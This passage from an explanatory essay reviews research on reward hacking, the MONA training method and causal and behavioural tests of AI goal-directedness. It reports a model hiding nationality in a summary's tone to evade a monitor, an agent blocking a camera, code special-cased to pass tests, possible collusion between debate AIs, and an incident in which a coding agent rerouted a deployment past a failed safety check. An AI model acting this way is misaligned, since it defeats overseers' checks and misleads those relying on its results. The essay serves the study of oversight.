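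The second experiment used the main version of the loan task described earlier, in which the model summarised the application and then made the decision itself from that summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model received a reward of 1 if its decision matched the label in the data and −1 if not. Whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted 70% of the labels, and nationality predicted all of them. A model that ignored nationality could therefore earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average for its decision.

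Ordinary training exceeded that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. When the experimenters changed only the applicant's nationality, the model's performance fell sharply, which shows that nationality influenced its decisions. Its summaries described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. The experimenters ran each method five times.

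The experimenters once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model with ordinary training still didn't mention nationality and still encoded it in the tone. This was in effect a causal test of the training process, because training was run again with one mechanism changed. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, so training rarely tried responses that mentioned it. Real training doesn't always find the best response, so it can fail to adapt even when the reward changes.

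The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four grid with two boxes. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can get both boxes in by pushing one in front of the camera. The approval comes from the value function of a policy that does the task as intended, which gives that policy's expected future reward from each situation.

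In the published data, which Heath re-analysed, a neural network with ordinary training hacked its reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked and almost always did the task as intended. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the training removed this behaviour. MONA must therefore do more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

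They also varied how many steps of later reward the agent could consider. Hacking appeared once this horizon was long enough for the agent to connect blocking the camera with the extra reward. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons it still behaved well without hacking. Lindner recalls this range as roughly five to fifteen steps and was surprised at how little the errors mattered. Random errors are a mild challenge, though, because they don't consistently favour the first step of a hack. Human mistakes may be more systematic, and Lindner considers their effect an open question.

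### The cost in performance

MONA almost always earns less measured reward. In these experiments this was good because the reward was flawed. With a sound reward, it would mean giving up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The standard example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players but turned out to be excellent, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have struggled to learn it.

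Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that this example shows much. Commentators found the move unusual but didn't dismiss it once they had seen it. He suggests training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments to see how far it can surpass the amateur. Lindner expects a large gain because judging is easier than inventing. For example, he often recognises an excellent research proposal that he couldn't have come up with.

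Farquhar and colleagues prove a modest version of this for the case where the approval for each action is the value an expert would achieve by taking over afterwards. If three actions are worth 5, 7 and 9, and the expert would have taken the one worth 7, MONA takes the one worth 9. With perfect training, MONA therefore does at least as well as the expert from every situation, whereas perfect imitation only matches the expert.

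*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) examines when rewards for individual steps lead to the best final outcome. Maximising total step reward guarantees this only if every action that is best by the step rewards is also best for the outcome. A tie for best breaks the guarantee if one of the tied actions is worse for the outcome. The paper also warns that scores based only on the latest event can miss earlier evidence about an action's value. An overseer who rates a coding assistant's fiftieth step without remembering the first forty-nine could make this mistake.

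Heath's learned approver seemed to reduce performance much more than a perfect one did, but the agents trained for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations ran only once. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may reflect a weak training signal rather than a safe one.

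Another problem is the approver's design, which used two classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. The reward was the difference between the two probabilities. Training the second classifier requires examples of hacking that someone has already identified, but the appeal of MONA is that the overseer doesn't need to identify any.

Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose hacks people can't reliably detect. In early 2025, they didn't recommend it for existing systems, because monitoring and fixing individual hacks still worked well enough. Lindner most wanted follow-up work to provide a realistic demonstration, because nobody would build a coding agent the way the experiment did.

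### Whose foresight is it?

The immediate reward in MONA responds directly to what actions lead to. Whether the longer-term foresight belongs to the human depends on how the overseer arrives at the rating. Farquhar and colleagues describe six methods, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer forms the rating | What the AI can get credit for |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Steps the overseer could make use of |
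| Predicts how useful the action will be if the AI continues | Steps whose value the overseer can see, even if they couldn't do the rest |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Any step the forecasters expect to pay off, including a hack the overseer wouldn't recognise |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and looks at the result | Steps that also nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
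| Lets the AI finish in a simulator | Nearly everything that pays off under ordinary training |
| Lets the AI finish in the real world | Everything that pays off under ordinary training |

With the methods at the top of the table, training adapts to a change in an action's long-term effects only if the overseer learns of the change. If thorough tests became pointless, the assistant would go on writing them until the overseer stopped valuing them. The overseer is the source of agency for everything beyond the immediate reward. With the methods at the bottom, the ratings follow the results whatever the overseer thinks, so the overseer only passes on the results. The loan experiment in which a frozen model made the decisions failed for this reason.

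An overseer with more accurate foresight doesn't always make MONA safer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the highest future reward any policy could achieve, MONA learns a policy that is optimal for that reward. In Camera Dropbox, the optimal policy for the flawed reward is to block the camera, so an overseer who predicted that reward perfectly and approved of whatever raised it would teach the agent to block the camera. MONA protects against a hack if the overseer doesn't foresee that it will raise the reward, or foresees this but objects to the method.

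Drawing on an objection by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Filan argues that the danger lies between these two cases, where an overseer can tell that an action will lead to a high reward but can't tell that the reward will come about in a bad way. Suppose an AI writes the opening of a book, and the overseer imagines the finished book selling well but doesn't realise that it will be propaganda. The overseer approves the opening, and that approval rewards the first step of a harmful plan.

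Lindner thinks this is uncommon, because someone who can predict the result will usually understand how it comes about, but he accepts that it could happen with a prediction market. Filan's better example is an AI that hands part of its task to another optimiser, such as a program or a company. The overseer can expect the optimiser to meet its target without being able to predict how. Lindner agrees that approving this amounts to rewarding the outcome in advance, and he has no general solution. The problem seems serious for any agent that delegates, since people often delegate to avoid working out the details.

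MONA also doesn't prevent hacks within a single step. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for length helped to discourage this. The remedy is to use steps small enough for the overseer to judge. Lindner would choose the largest step in which the AI can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from.

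Even with small steps and good ratings, removing the reward for a long hack doesn't guarantee that the AI won't carry one out. Imagine two paths with these rewards:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Path B | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that considers one step takes path A, one that considers two steps takes path B, and one that considers all three takes path A again. A short-sighted agent can therefore find the best long plan by accident, and it could find a hack the same way. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than searching for hacks, since harmful plans that look good at every stage should be hard to find by accident. As with decoupled approval, a model may also have its own aims from earlier training.

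### Telling a model that its actions have new effects

An experimenter can tell a language model that its actions now have different effects, just as they could tell a person. The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but its behaviour depends on what the conversation contains, so it can adapt without further training.

Whether anything has adapted depends on how the modeller divides up the variables. The same fixed function produced every answer, so if the modeller treats the news about the effects as another input, the model's rule hasn't changed. But if the news applies to every later proposal in the conversation, the modeller can treat each proposal as a separate run, and the rule connecting requests to proposals has then changed between runs.

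To test an assistant this way, an experimenter could describe the two plans and the reviewer in many fresh conversations and ask for a proposal each time. The prompt shouldn't say whether to aim for approval or for good results, or the test would mostly measure obedience. A model that works for approval and one that works for outcomes, with failures counting against it, would then behave differently:

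| Success chances (plan 1, plan 2) | Reviewer approves | Works for approval | Works for outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6 | Both | Either plan | Plan 2 |
| 0.9, 0.4 | Both | Either plan | Plan 1 |
| 0.3, 0.6 | Only plan 1 | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
| 0.9, 0.4 | Only plan 2 | Plan 2 | Plan 1 |

The last two rows are the most informative because the plan that wins approval is likely to fail. A model that optimizes for outcomes would not propose that plan, even if this led to a rejection.

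A further condition tests whether the model's proposals depend on their having an effect. The experimenter tells the model that a coin toss will choose the plan and that nobody will read its proposal. If the proposals still follow the plans' chances of success, the model may be naming the better plan out of habit rather than to influence the choice.

If a model doesn't adapt, the experimenter could test whether it can predict the effects of the change by asking it, in separate conversations, what each proposal would lead to. If its predictions are correct but its proposals stay the same, the model has information about the change but doesn't use it when choosing proposals.

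### Measuring goal-directedness

A yes-or-no test doesn't show how strongly a system pursues a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score based on how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a given goal. They model an imperfect pursuer of the goal, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. In a single decision, the score is:

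```
the highest value, over all β, of
E[ log(predicted probability of the action) − log(1 / number of actions) ]
```

For example, suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and heads towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that direction a probability of 0.8:

```
0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5  =  −0.50 + 0.69  =  0.19
```

A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect.

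A thermostat does very well on this measure. Suppose the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and it cools whenever the heater is off. A thermostat that always switches correctly scores 0.69 for moving the room towards its target. If the heater is replaced with a unit that cools the room when on and lets it warm up when off, every action moves the room away from the target. The thermostat still scores 0.69, because its actions are just as predictable when they always fail. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative in such cases.

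The score therefore measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in current conditions, while the causal test checks whether the behaviour would change in new ones. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues could help distinguish true goals from ones that only fit the behaviour seen in the observed conditions.

Their experiments used a small grid world with a cliff and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent towards it. The score fell towards zero as the agent acted more randomly. It also fell when the experimenters enlarged the target area, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of trying to reach it. Similarly, if a reviewer approves almost everything, an assistant's high approval rate is weak evidence that it is seeking approval.

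The choice of goal also matters. Given enough freedom to invent utility functions, any deterministic system gets the top goal-directedness score for the goal of producing exactly the actions it produces, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be pointless. Another result applies to approval loops. Suppose an assistant's proposals can affect whether a customer renews a contract, but only through the customer's approval. The assistant then scores at least as high for some goal concerning approval as for any goal concerning renewal. Its behaviour in normal conditions therefore can't show that it pursues approval only as a means to renewal.

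### Do language models use what they can do?

A system may also get a low score because it lacks ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from effort by testing the parts of a task on their own:

```
goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)
```

Suppose random choices would produce a tower 15 cm high, and the model's skill at measuring blocks implies that the model could build one 18 cm high. If the model builds a tower of 17.1 cm, it scores (17.1 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.7. A model with poor skills can still score 1 by making full use of them.

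The tasks involved three to five simulated blocks. In one, a model could measure the blocks any number of times with a noisy instrument, and then had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Other tasks asked for two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with distractions and actions that went wrong. The experimenters tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task thirty times for each number of blocks.

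Most models didn't fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead with an inferior tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. The length of the conversation didn't explain the shortfall. The models ranked similarly across tasks. In one test, Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

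These models are now old, and newer ones may put in more effort. The results still affect how to interpret a causal test in any conversation, because the test assumes best responses. A model that skips a second measurement of a block may also fail to work out that its proposals have new effects. Everitt and colleagues also measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Training may have given the model other goals, such as finishing quickly, and an apparent lack of effort may come from pursuing one of those.

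*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changes a model's surroundings and compares its actions with good ones. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult and with tasks that required intermediate goals, but it was influenced by irrelevant cues that looked like goals. In an approval experiment, the word "approved" beside a plan might work as such a cue, so the experimenter should vary the wording while keeping the effects the same. The study also uses probes, which are meant to extract information from a model's internal activity, to look for signs of the goal before and after the model reasons. Probes could help when the model's behaviour is consistent with two different goals.

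### What a system must know in order to adapt

A system that adapts well to many changes needs to know something about how its actions work. Richens and Everitt proved a version of this in 2024, which Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, summarises: an agent that can adapt to shifts in its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Their theorem covers only tasks in which the decision affects the utility directly and not through anything else in the environment:

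```
Covered:      Decision → Utility ← Weather
Not covered:  Proposal → Approval → Utility
```

The first diagram fits a person choosing whether to carry an umbrella, since the choice doesn't affect the weather, but it doesn't fit an assistant that works through an approver. Ceriscioli reports that later work with Karthika Mohan extended the result to tasks where the decision acts through the environment. Ceriscioli's example is a lawn-watering controller whose utility depends on how moist the lawn becomes.

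The extended result suggests that in an approval loop, an assistant that can adapt to any change in how its approver reacts must have learned how those reactions work. If flattery affects approval, this knowledge includes the effect of flattery. A designer who wants an assistant to adapt well to people therefore can't rely on it being ignorant of how to influence them, and has to make sure that it gains nothing by influencing them.

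The theorem allows a system to behave well without such knowledge. A thermostat works without a model of heating because its designers had one, and a frozen policy may rely on what its training process learned. A language model that adapts to a new reviewer during a conversation needs the knowledge itself. Ceriscioli hopes to extract such knowledge, including which parts of its surroundings an agent considers safe to manipulate, by observing how agents' decisions change. For an assistant, those parts could include the person who approves its plans.

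## Human and AI as one agent

The causal test examines each decision rule separately. It finds two agents in the two-plan loop, but someone might predict the loop's behaviour by treating the programmer and the assistant as one agent that wants plans to succeed. Researchers have studied this kind of description for actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning and the closest published analogue to an approval loop. The critic rates actions, much as an approver does, and the actor follows the ratings.

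### The actor, the critic and the missing incentive

Suppose a delivery robot can take the main road or the back road. It arrives on time with probability 0.8 by the main road and 0.3 by the back road. The reward is 1 for arriving on time and 0.2 for arriving late. The critic rates each road by its expected reward, and the actor takes the road with the higher rating:

```
main road:  0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84
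back road:  0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44
```

In the model that Kenton and colleagues use, the actor's utility is the rating of the action it takes. The critic's utility is −(reward − rating)², so the critic does best by predicting accurately:

```
Road → Arrival → Reward → Accuracy
Road → Rating → Accuracy
Critic's ratings → Rating
```

Neither part seems to have a reason to influence when the robot arrives. No path leads from the road through the arrival to the rating, the actor's only objective. The critic's accuracy depends on the arrival, but no path leads from the critic's ratings to the arrival. The actor follows the ratings because its rule has adapted to them, but this influence runs between mechanisms, so the ordinary graph doesn't show it. Under the single-agent criterion, therefore, neither part has an instrumental control incentive on the arrival.

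But the robot clearly does steer towards arriving on time. Suppose roadworks swap the two roads' chances:

| Situation | Rating of main road | Rating of back road | Road taken | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the roadworks | 0.84 | 0.44 | Main | 0.84 |
| After, once the critic has learned | 0.44 | 0.84 | Back | 0.84 |
| After, with the critic's ratings held fixed | 0.84 | 0.44 | Main | 0.44 |

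Christiano's 2019 objection to incentive analysis rested on a case like this. Kenton and colleagues reply that the actor and the critic are both agents, so a suitable criterion would have to capture their joint influence.

They also offer a coarser diagram with the critic left out:

```
Road (decision) → Arrival (chance) → Reward (utility)
```

Here the single-agent criterion gives the expected answer, a control incentive on the arrival. However, the paper doesn't justify leaving out the critic.

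### Replacing the critic with a person

A critic only has to predict reward accurately, so if both roads led to a low reward, it would do its job perfectly by predicting a low reward for each. The goal of high reward therefore appears only when the two parts work together. In the two-plan loop, by contrast, the programmer already wants plans to succeed, so the pair's apparent goal could simply be the programmer's.

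A critic trained on observed rewards also learns to give high ratings to any strategy that has earned reward, whether or not anyone understands why it worked. An overseer who relies on their own estimates gives no credit for strategies they don't understand, as Farquhar and colleagues point out.

People's ratings may also depend on how the learner has been behaving. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The dog behaved badly, tolerably or well in the first two rounds. In the third round it always took the tolerable route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50.

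MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people rate an action by its *advantage*, which is how much better it is than what the learner usually does. Suppose the bad route is worth 0, the tolerable one 6 and the good one 10. These invented values give the following predictions for the tolerable route, beside the real ratings of its first step:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Predicted rating | Average rating in the experiment |
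|---|---|---|
| Bad | 6 | 9.8 |
| Tolerable | 0 | −18.3 |
| Good | −4 | −10.8 |

The workers rated the same step positively when it was an improvement and negatively otherwise. The middle row doesn't fit the theory, which predicts a neutral rating when the dog's behaviour hasn't changed. They may also have been penalising the dog for still falling short of the goal.

In causal terms, these trainers' rules respond to the learner's rule. The critic in the robot example has no such link, since it rates each road by its expected reward, whichever road the actor usually takes. The contrast is only partial, because many actor-critic methods also turn the critic's estimates into a measure of advantage. The link matters for treating a pair as one agent because two rules that respond to each other can settle into more than one stable combination.

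### When one agent is an accurate description

Jørgensen and colleagues give the missing argument for leaving out the critic. They treat a group as a collective agent if one can correctly predict its joint behaviour by assuming that it rationally pursues a goal. The members don't need to have the same aims, let alone the shared intentions that many philosophers require. Buyers and sellers in a market could qualify, as could insects and the flowers they pollinate.

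Their definition of an agent is relative to a utility function and a notion of rationality. The usual notion is best response, which means maximising expected utility given what everyone else does.

A non-trivial agent must also change its behaviour in response to other mechanisms, which excludes the rock with a constant utility. The claim that the rock is an agent can't be proved wrong, because it makes no real predictions.

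The next step is to compare a detailed model of the group with a simpler one. The modeller specifies which detailed variables each simple variable stands for, how to translate their values, and how to translate interventions on their mechanisms. The simple model is a *mechanised abstraction* if these two procedures always give the same probabilities:

```
intervene in the detailed model → solve it → translate the result
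translate the intervention → make it in the simple model → solve it
```

For the robot, the simple model keeps the road, the arrival and the reward. If the experimenter swaps the chances of arriving on time, the critic in the detailed model changes its ratings and the actor takes the back road. The single reward-maximising agent in the simple model also takes the back road. The two models agree whatever the chances and rewards are, because the critic's rating of a road equals the expected reward that the single agent would calculate. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for a system with two actions and two states. The simple model is therefore accurate, and one can use it to find the control incentive on the arrival.

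The proof doesn't cover interventions on the critic, because the simple model has no critic. One such intervention was holding the critic's ratings fixed after the roadworks, which kept the robot on the main road, where it earned 0.44. The definition permits this omission because it only compares interventions that have a translation in the simple model.

The proof also assumes that the critic rates both roads accurately, which its utility doesn't guarantee. Suppose that after the roadworks the critic correctly rates the main road at 0.44 but wrongly rates the back road at 0.1. The actor takes the main road, so the critic's mistake about the back road never lowers its utility. Neither part can do better by changing alone, although a single agent would switch roads and earn 0.84. An approval loop can get stuck in the same way. If the programmer rejects one kind of plan, an assistant scored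 on approval stops proposing it, and the programmer never sees that such plans have improved.

### Ruling out a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups cannot form a non-trivial agent. If every part of a group follows a fixed rule that doesn't respond to any other mechanism, the group's combined rule is fixed too. This result requires that every possible intervention in the simple model match one in the detailed model, and that the simple model not merge different inputs.

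The condition about inputs prevents a false alarm. Suppose a frozen assistant always patches small bugs and rewrites the code around large ones. If the share of small bugs falls from 80% to 20%, so does the share of bugs it patches. Someone whose model recorded only that there was a bug, and not its size, would think the assistant had changed its rule.

This result implies that a frozen assistant and a frozen automated approver cannot form a non-trivial agent together, however clever their joint behaviour looks. It doesn't cover a frozen assistant with an attentive programmer, because the programmer's rule still adapts. It also doesn't cover an assistant and an approver that are both still in training.

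That last case is a concern for designs in which one AI checks another. In AI safety via debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides to help a judge find the truth. Jørgensen and colleagues note that this could fail if the debaters colluded and became, in effect, one agent with a different goal. Their result is reassuring only where the rules are fixed, and they say a fuller theory of when collective agency emerges is still needed.

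### Countries as agents

A simulation tests how well the idea works when the match is only approximate. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country sets its own pollution level by a vote. If q is that level and Q is the world total, a citizen's utility is:

```
a × q − b × q² − d × Q²
```

The numbers a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. A tax or a campaign can lower a citizen's value of a, which makes pollution less attractive to them. The simple model leaves out the citizens and uses one utility function of the same form for each country.

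A neural network learned to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, using 1,000 sets of changes. The experimenters then tested the resulting predictions on 500 new sets. For comparison, a baseline always predicted that pollution would stay at its original level. The errors in this table are averages over the tests, added up across the five countries:

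| How each country decides | Error when treating countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises its citizens' total utility, with payments that make honest reporting worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Lets a randomly chosen citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The 95.0% was expected, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of the same form, which makes each country a single agent under this system. The 88.6% is more informative because no such proof exists for median voting. It is still a favourable case, since all the simulated citizens had the same kind of utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism.

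In the random dictator example, each dictator pursues a goal consistently, so the example doesn't show that a country lacks goals. The problem is that nobody can predict whose preferences will count next. A company that sends each of an assistant's proposals to a random reviewer would create a similar problem. Even if every reviewer were careful and consistent, we might be able to predict very little from the claim that "the reviewers and the assistant want X".

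### Does the pair want what the programmer wants?

One can apply Jørgensen and colleagues' definitions to the two-plan loop, though they don't themselves analyse a human working with an AI. The simple model combines the plan and the approval into one variable, which records whether plan 1, plan 2 or nothing runs. The hypothesis is that the human and the AI, as a pair, want what benefits the programmer.

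This description is accurate only if what runs is best for the programmer after every change the simple model covers. The table below compares the two kinds of assistant, using invented numbers. As before, a success is worth 1 to the programmer and a failure −1, and an assistant that scores on approval proposes plan 1 when both plans would be approved. In the last row, the programmer wants to study how the system copes with failures, so a failure is worth 1 and a success −1, but the assistant's scoring stays the same.

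| Success chances (plan 1, plan 2) | Best for the programmer | Runs if the assistant scores on approval | Runs if the assistant scores on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6 | Plan 2 | Plan 2 | Plan 2 |
| 0.9, 0.4 | Plan 1 | Plan 1 | Plan 1 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.6, 0.9 | Plan 2 | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
| 0.3, 0.6, and the programmer wants failures | Plan 1 | Plan 1 | Nothing |

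The hypothesis fails for both assistants, but in different ways. When the assistant is scored on approval, the pair settles for an acceptable plan even though a better one is available. When the assistant is scored on outcomes, the pair finds the better plan but doesn't adapt when the programmer changes their mind. The assistant still avoids failures, so it offers plan 2, which the programmer rejects.

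A different goal could fit the approval column. If the pair cares only about the programmer's benefit from plan 1, every entry in the column is a best response. But plan 2 and doing nothing are equally good under this goal, so it doesn't predict which of them happens when plan 1 is a bad idea. The goal fits partly because it ranks these options equally, just as a constant utility fits a rock because it makes any behavior optimal.

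The description also requires both parties to learn of each change. If only the programmer finds out, an assistant that scores on outcomes may keep offering a plan the programmer now rejects.

Finally, the description leaves out changes inside the pair. If the programmer gets tired and starts to approve everything, the detailed model can represent what happens next, but the simple model can't because it has no approval variable. "The pair wants X" can therefore be a good summary of how a team responds to its market or its software, but it is useless for predicting what would happen if the AI influenced its approver.

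### Two agents with one utility

Kenton and colleagues analyze an assistance game in which a human and a robot have exactly the same utility, but only the human knows what they want, and the robot has to infer it from the human's actions. Each makes two decisions. Terminal edges run from the shared utility to all four decision rules, so the algorithm assigns every decision to a single agent.

Kenton and colleagues think the links between mechanisms are correct but the grouping is wrong, because the case breaks their assumption that separate agents have separate utilities. They suggest a possible remedy, sufficient recall, which would let decisions belong to one agent only if the links between their rules don't form a cycle.

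A single agent that remembers what it has seen can plan backwards from its last decision, so its decision rules don't depend on each other in a circle. In the assistance game they do, because the robot needs to know the human's rule to infer preferences from the human's actions, and the human needs to know how the robot will interpret those actions. The remedy would therefore treat the human and the robot as separate agents. If the robot could see the human's preferences directly, this reason for a cycle would disappear and the two might count as one agent, which seems reasonable for a pair with the same goal and no hidden preferences.

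Jørgensen and colleagues show that a shared utility isn't enough for their kind of collective agency either. Suppose a programmer and an assistant each choose between an old and a new release process without seeing the other's choice. Both receive the same payoff:

| | Assistant uses the old process | Assistant uses the new process |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer uses the old process | 1 | 0 |
| Programmer uses the new process | 0 | 2 |

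If both use the old process, neither gains by switching alone, so they can keep using it indefinitely. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick the new process. The detailed model has two stable solutions and the simple model has one, so the simple model is not a valid abstraction.

This changes if both use *first-mover rationality*, choosing as though the other will adapt to their choice. Each then picks the new process, and the single-agent description becomes accurate. Whether the pair is one agent thus depends on how its members reason as well as on what they want. An approval step can have a similar effect. If the assistant proposes a process first and the programmer responds in the best way to that proposal, the assistant's best choice is to propose the new process.

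The two methods give different results for this example because Kenton and colleagues' grouping rule detects a common goal, while an abstraction also requires the pair to pursue that goal as well as one agent would. The abstraction better predicts what the pair will do.

The result of Kenton and colleagues' rule also depends on how the modeller draws the utilities. Giving each party its own utility variable is enough for the rule to count them as separate agents, as in the two-plan loop. Jørgensen and colleagues object to using separate variables for a single quantity. In their example, one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. An experimenter can't change one agent's satisfaction without changing the other's, because the two are linked logically rather than causally. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this problem by defining utilities as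 functions of ordinary variables. In a coding loop, separate variables are justified if the company can change how it scores the assistant without changing what benefits the programmer.

### The choice of variables

The modeller's choices affect more than utilities. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint that determines how a factory builds a thermometer, which in turn determines whether its readings are correct. Three modellers who include different variables get different answers:

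| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

These answers are consistent because the two models define the thermometer's mechanism differently. In the first, the mechanism is how the factory turns a blueprint into an instrument, which doesn't depend on what people want to measure. In the second, it is whatever determines which thermometers exist, including the designer's choice. Similarly, if a model of the coding loop includes what runs but not who proposed or approved it, we may find one decision and one agent.

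Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include things that an agent might use or value, and to make sure that one can measure and change each variable and its mechanism. A variable's possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and no variable's value should rule out another's by logic alone. This advice excludes many bad models, but it allows all three models of the thermometer.

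### Is agency only relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency depends on choices of this kind, which they call a reference frame. They start from a common definition: an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. Each of these properties, they argue, requires a prior choice.

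Separating an agent from its surroundings requires drawing a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may be part of the person or part of the world depending on what they are doing with it. For a learning algorithm, the boundary could include a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and this choice can change the algorithm's best policy.

The source of an action depends on which causal variables one chooses. Abel and colleagues base this point on Kenton and colleagues' remarks about frames. Goals are a problem because one can find a goal for anything. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, and one can count this as adapting or as always doing the same thing.

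Abel and colleagues argue convincingly that a verdict on agency requires these choices. They also make the stronger claim that the choices are arbitrary, but their case for it is weaker. They acknowledge that they have neither a formal definition of a reference frame nor a proof, and they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. One candidate they mention, drawn from Dennett, is to choose the frame that best predicts or explains the system, and if that principle is sound, the choice isn't arbitrary.

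The causal test also partly answers the argument about goals. The broken thermostat sets the temperature to 20 degrees regardless of the consequences, so no terminal edge leads into its rule and it has no goal under the test. An observer can't invent a goal for it within a given model, though the result still depends on which variables the model includes.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a system's internal states. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The voting simulation is a small example, and it suggests a less pessimistic conclusion. The experimenters chose to model countries as agents, but they did not choose whether the model would succeed with median voting or fail with random dictators.

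A question whose answer depends on the frame can still be meaningful. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground. Both are correct, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Agency has no such general conversion rule. A mechanised abstraction connects some pairs of frames, but where none exists, as with the two release processes, the simpler frame gives wrong predictions.

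So when two people disagree about whether a programmer and an assistant are one agent, they should first say which variables they include and which changes they want to predict. They may find that they don't disagree. The one-agent description may be accurate for a manager who wants to know how the team will respond when the chances of success change. A safety reviewer who wants to know whether the assistant would gain by wearing the programmer down needs a model in which the programmer's approval is a separate variable. But the reviewer also needs the combined view, because examining the robot's actor and critic only separately could lead someone to conclude that nothing in the robot was trying to arrive on time.

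## Why being an agent is not the same as being in control

A safety reviewer who gives the programmer's approval its own variable may well find that the programmer is an agent, meaning that the programmer's rule for approving plans depends on the plans' consequences. Control is the reverse, where the consequences depend on the rule. Suppose a programmer reads every plan, rejects the bad ones, and would change their standards if the consequences changed, but the assistant responds to each rejection by getting the same result another way. The programmer still passes the causal test for agency, even though rejecting a plan doesn't change the result.

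Coding agents sometimes work around a barrier like this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A deployment command failed a safety check, so the agent retried it with an option that skips the check.

### When a human can override the AI

In the usual model of reinforcement learning, the action the policy selects is the action that happens. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop this assumption. Their modified-action process has an extra function, P_A, which gives the probability that each action really happens:

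```
ordinary process:         action drawn from π(a | s)
modified-action process:  action drawn from P_A(a | π, s)
```

Here s is the current state and π is the whole policy, so P_A can describe a person who grabs the wheel of a car or a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act. It also covers accidental changes, such as a damaged motor.

Kenton and colleagues redraw this process as a game graph and work out its links between mechanisms. For a single step, the main parts are:

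```
Choice (decision) → Executed action (chance) → Next state (chance) → Utility

Mechanism of Executed action → AI's rule
```

The second line means the AI adapts to how people tend to override it. The 2021 diagram showed this with an arrow into a node for the policy, which readers could take to mean that the AI sees each override before it chooses. In the new version, the AI can know the general pattern of overrides but not whether its next action will be overridden.

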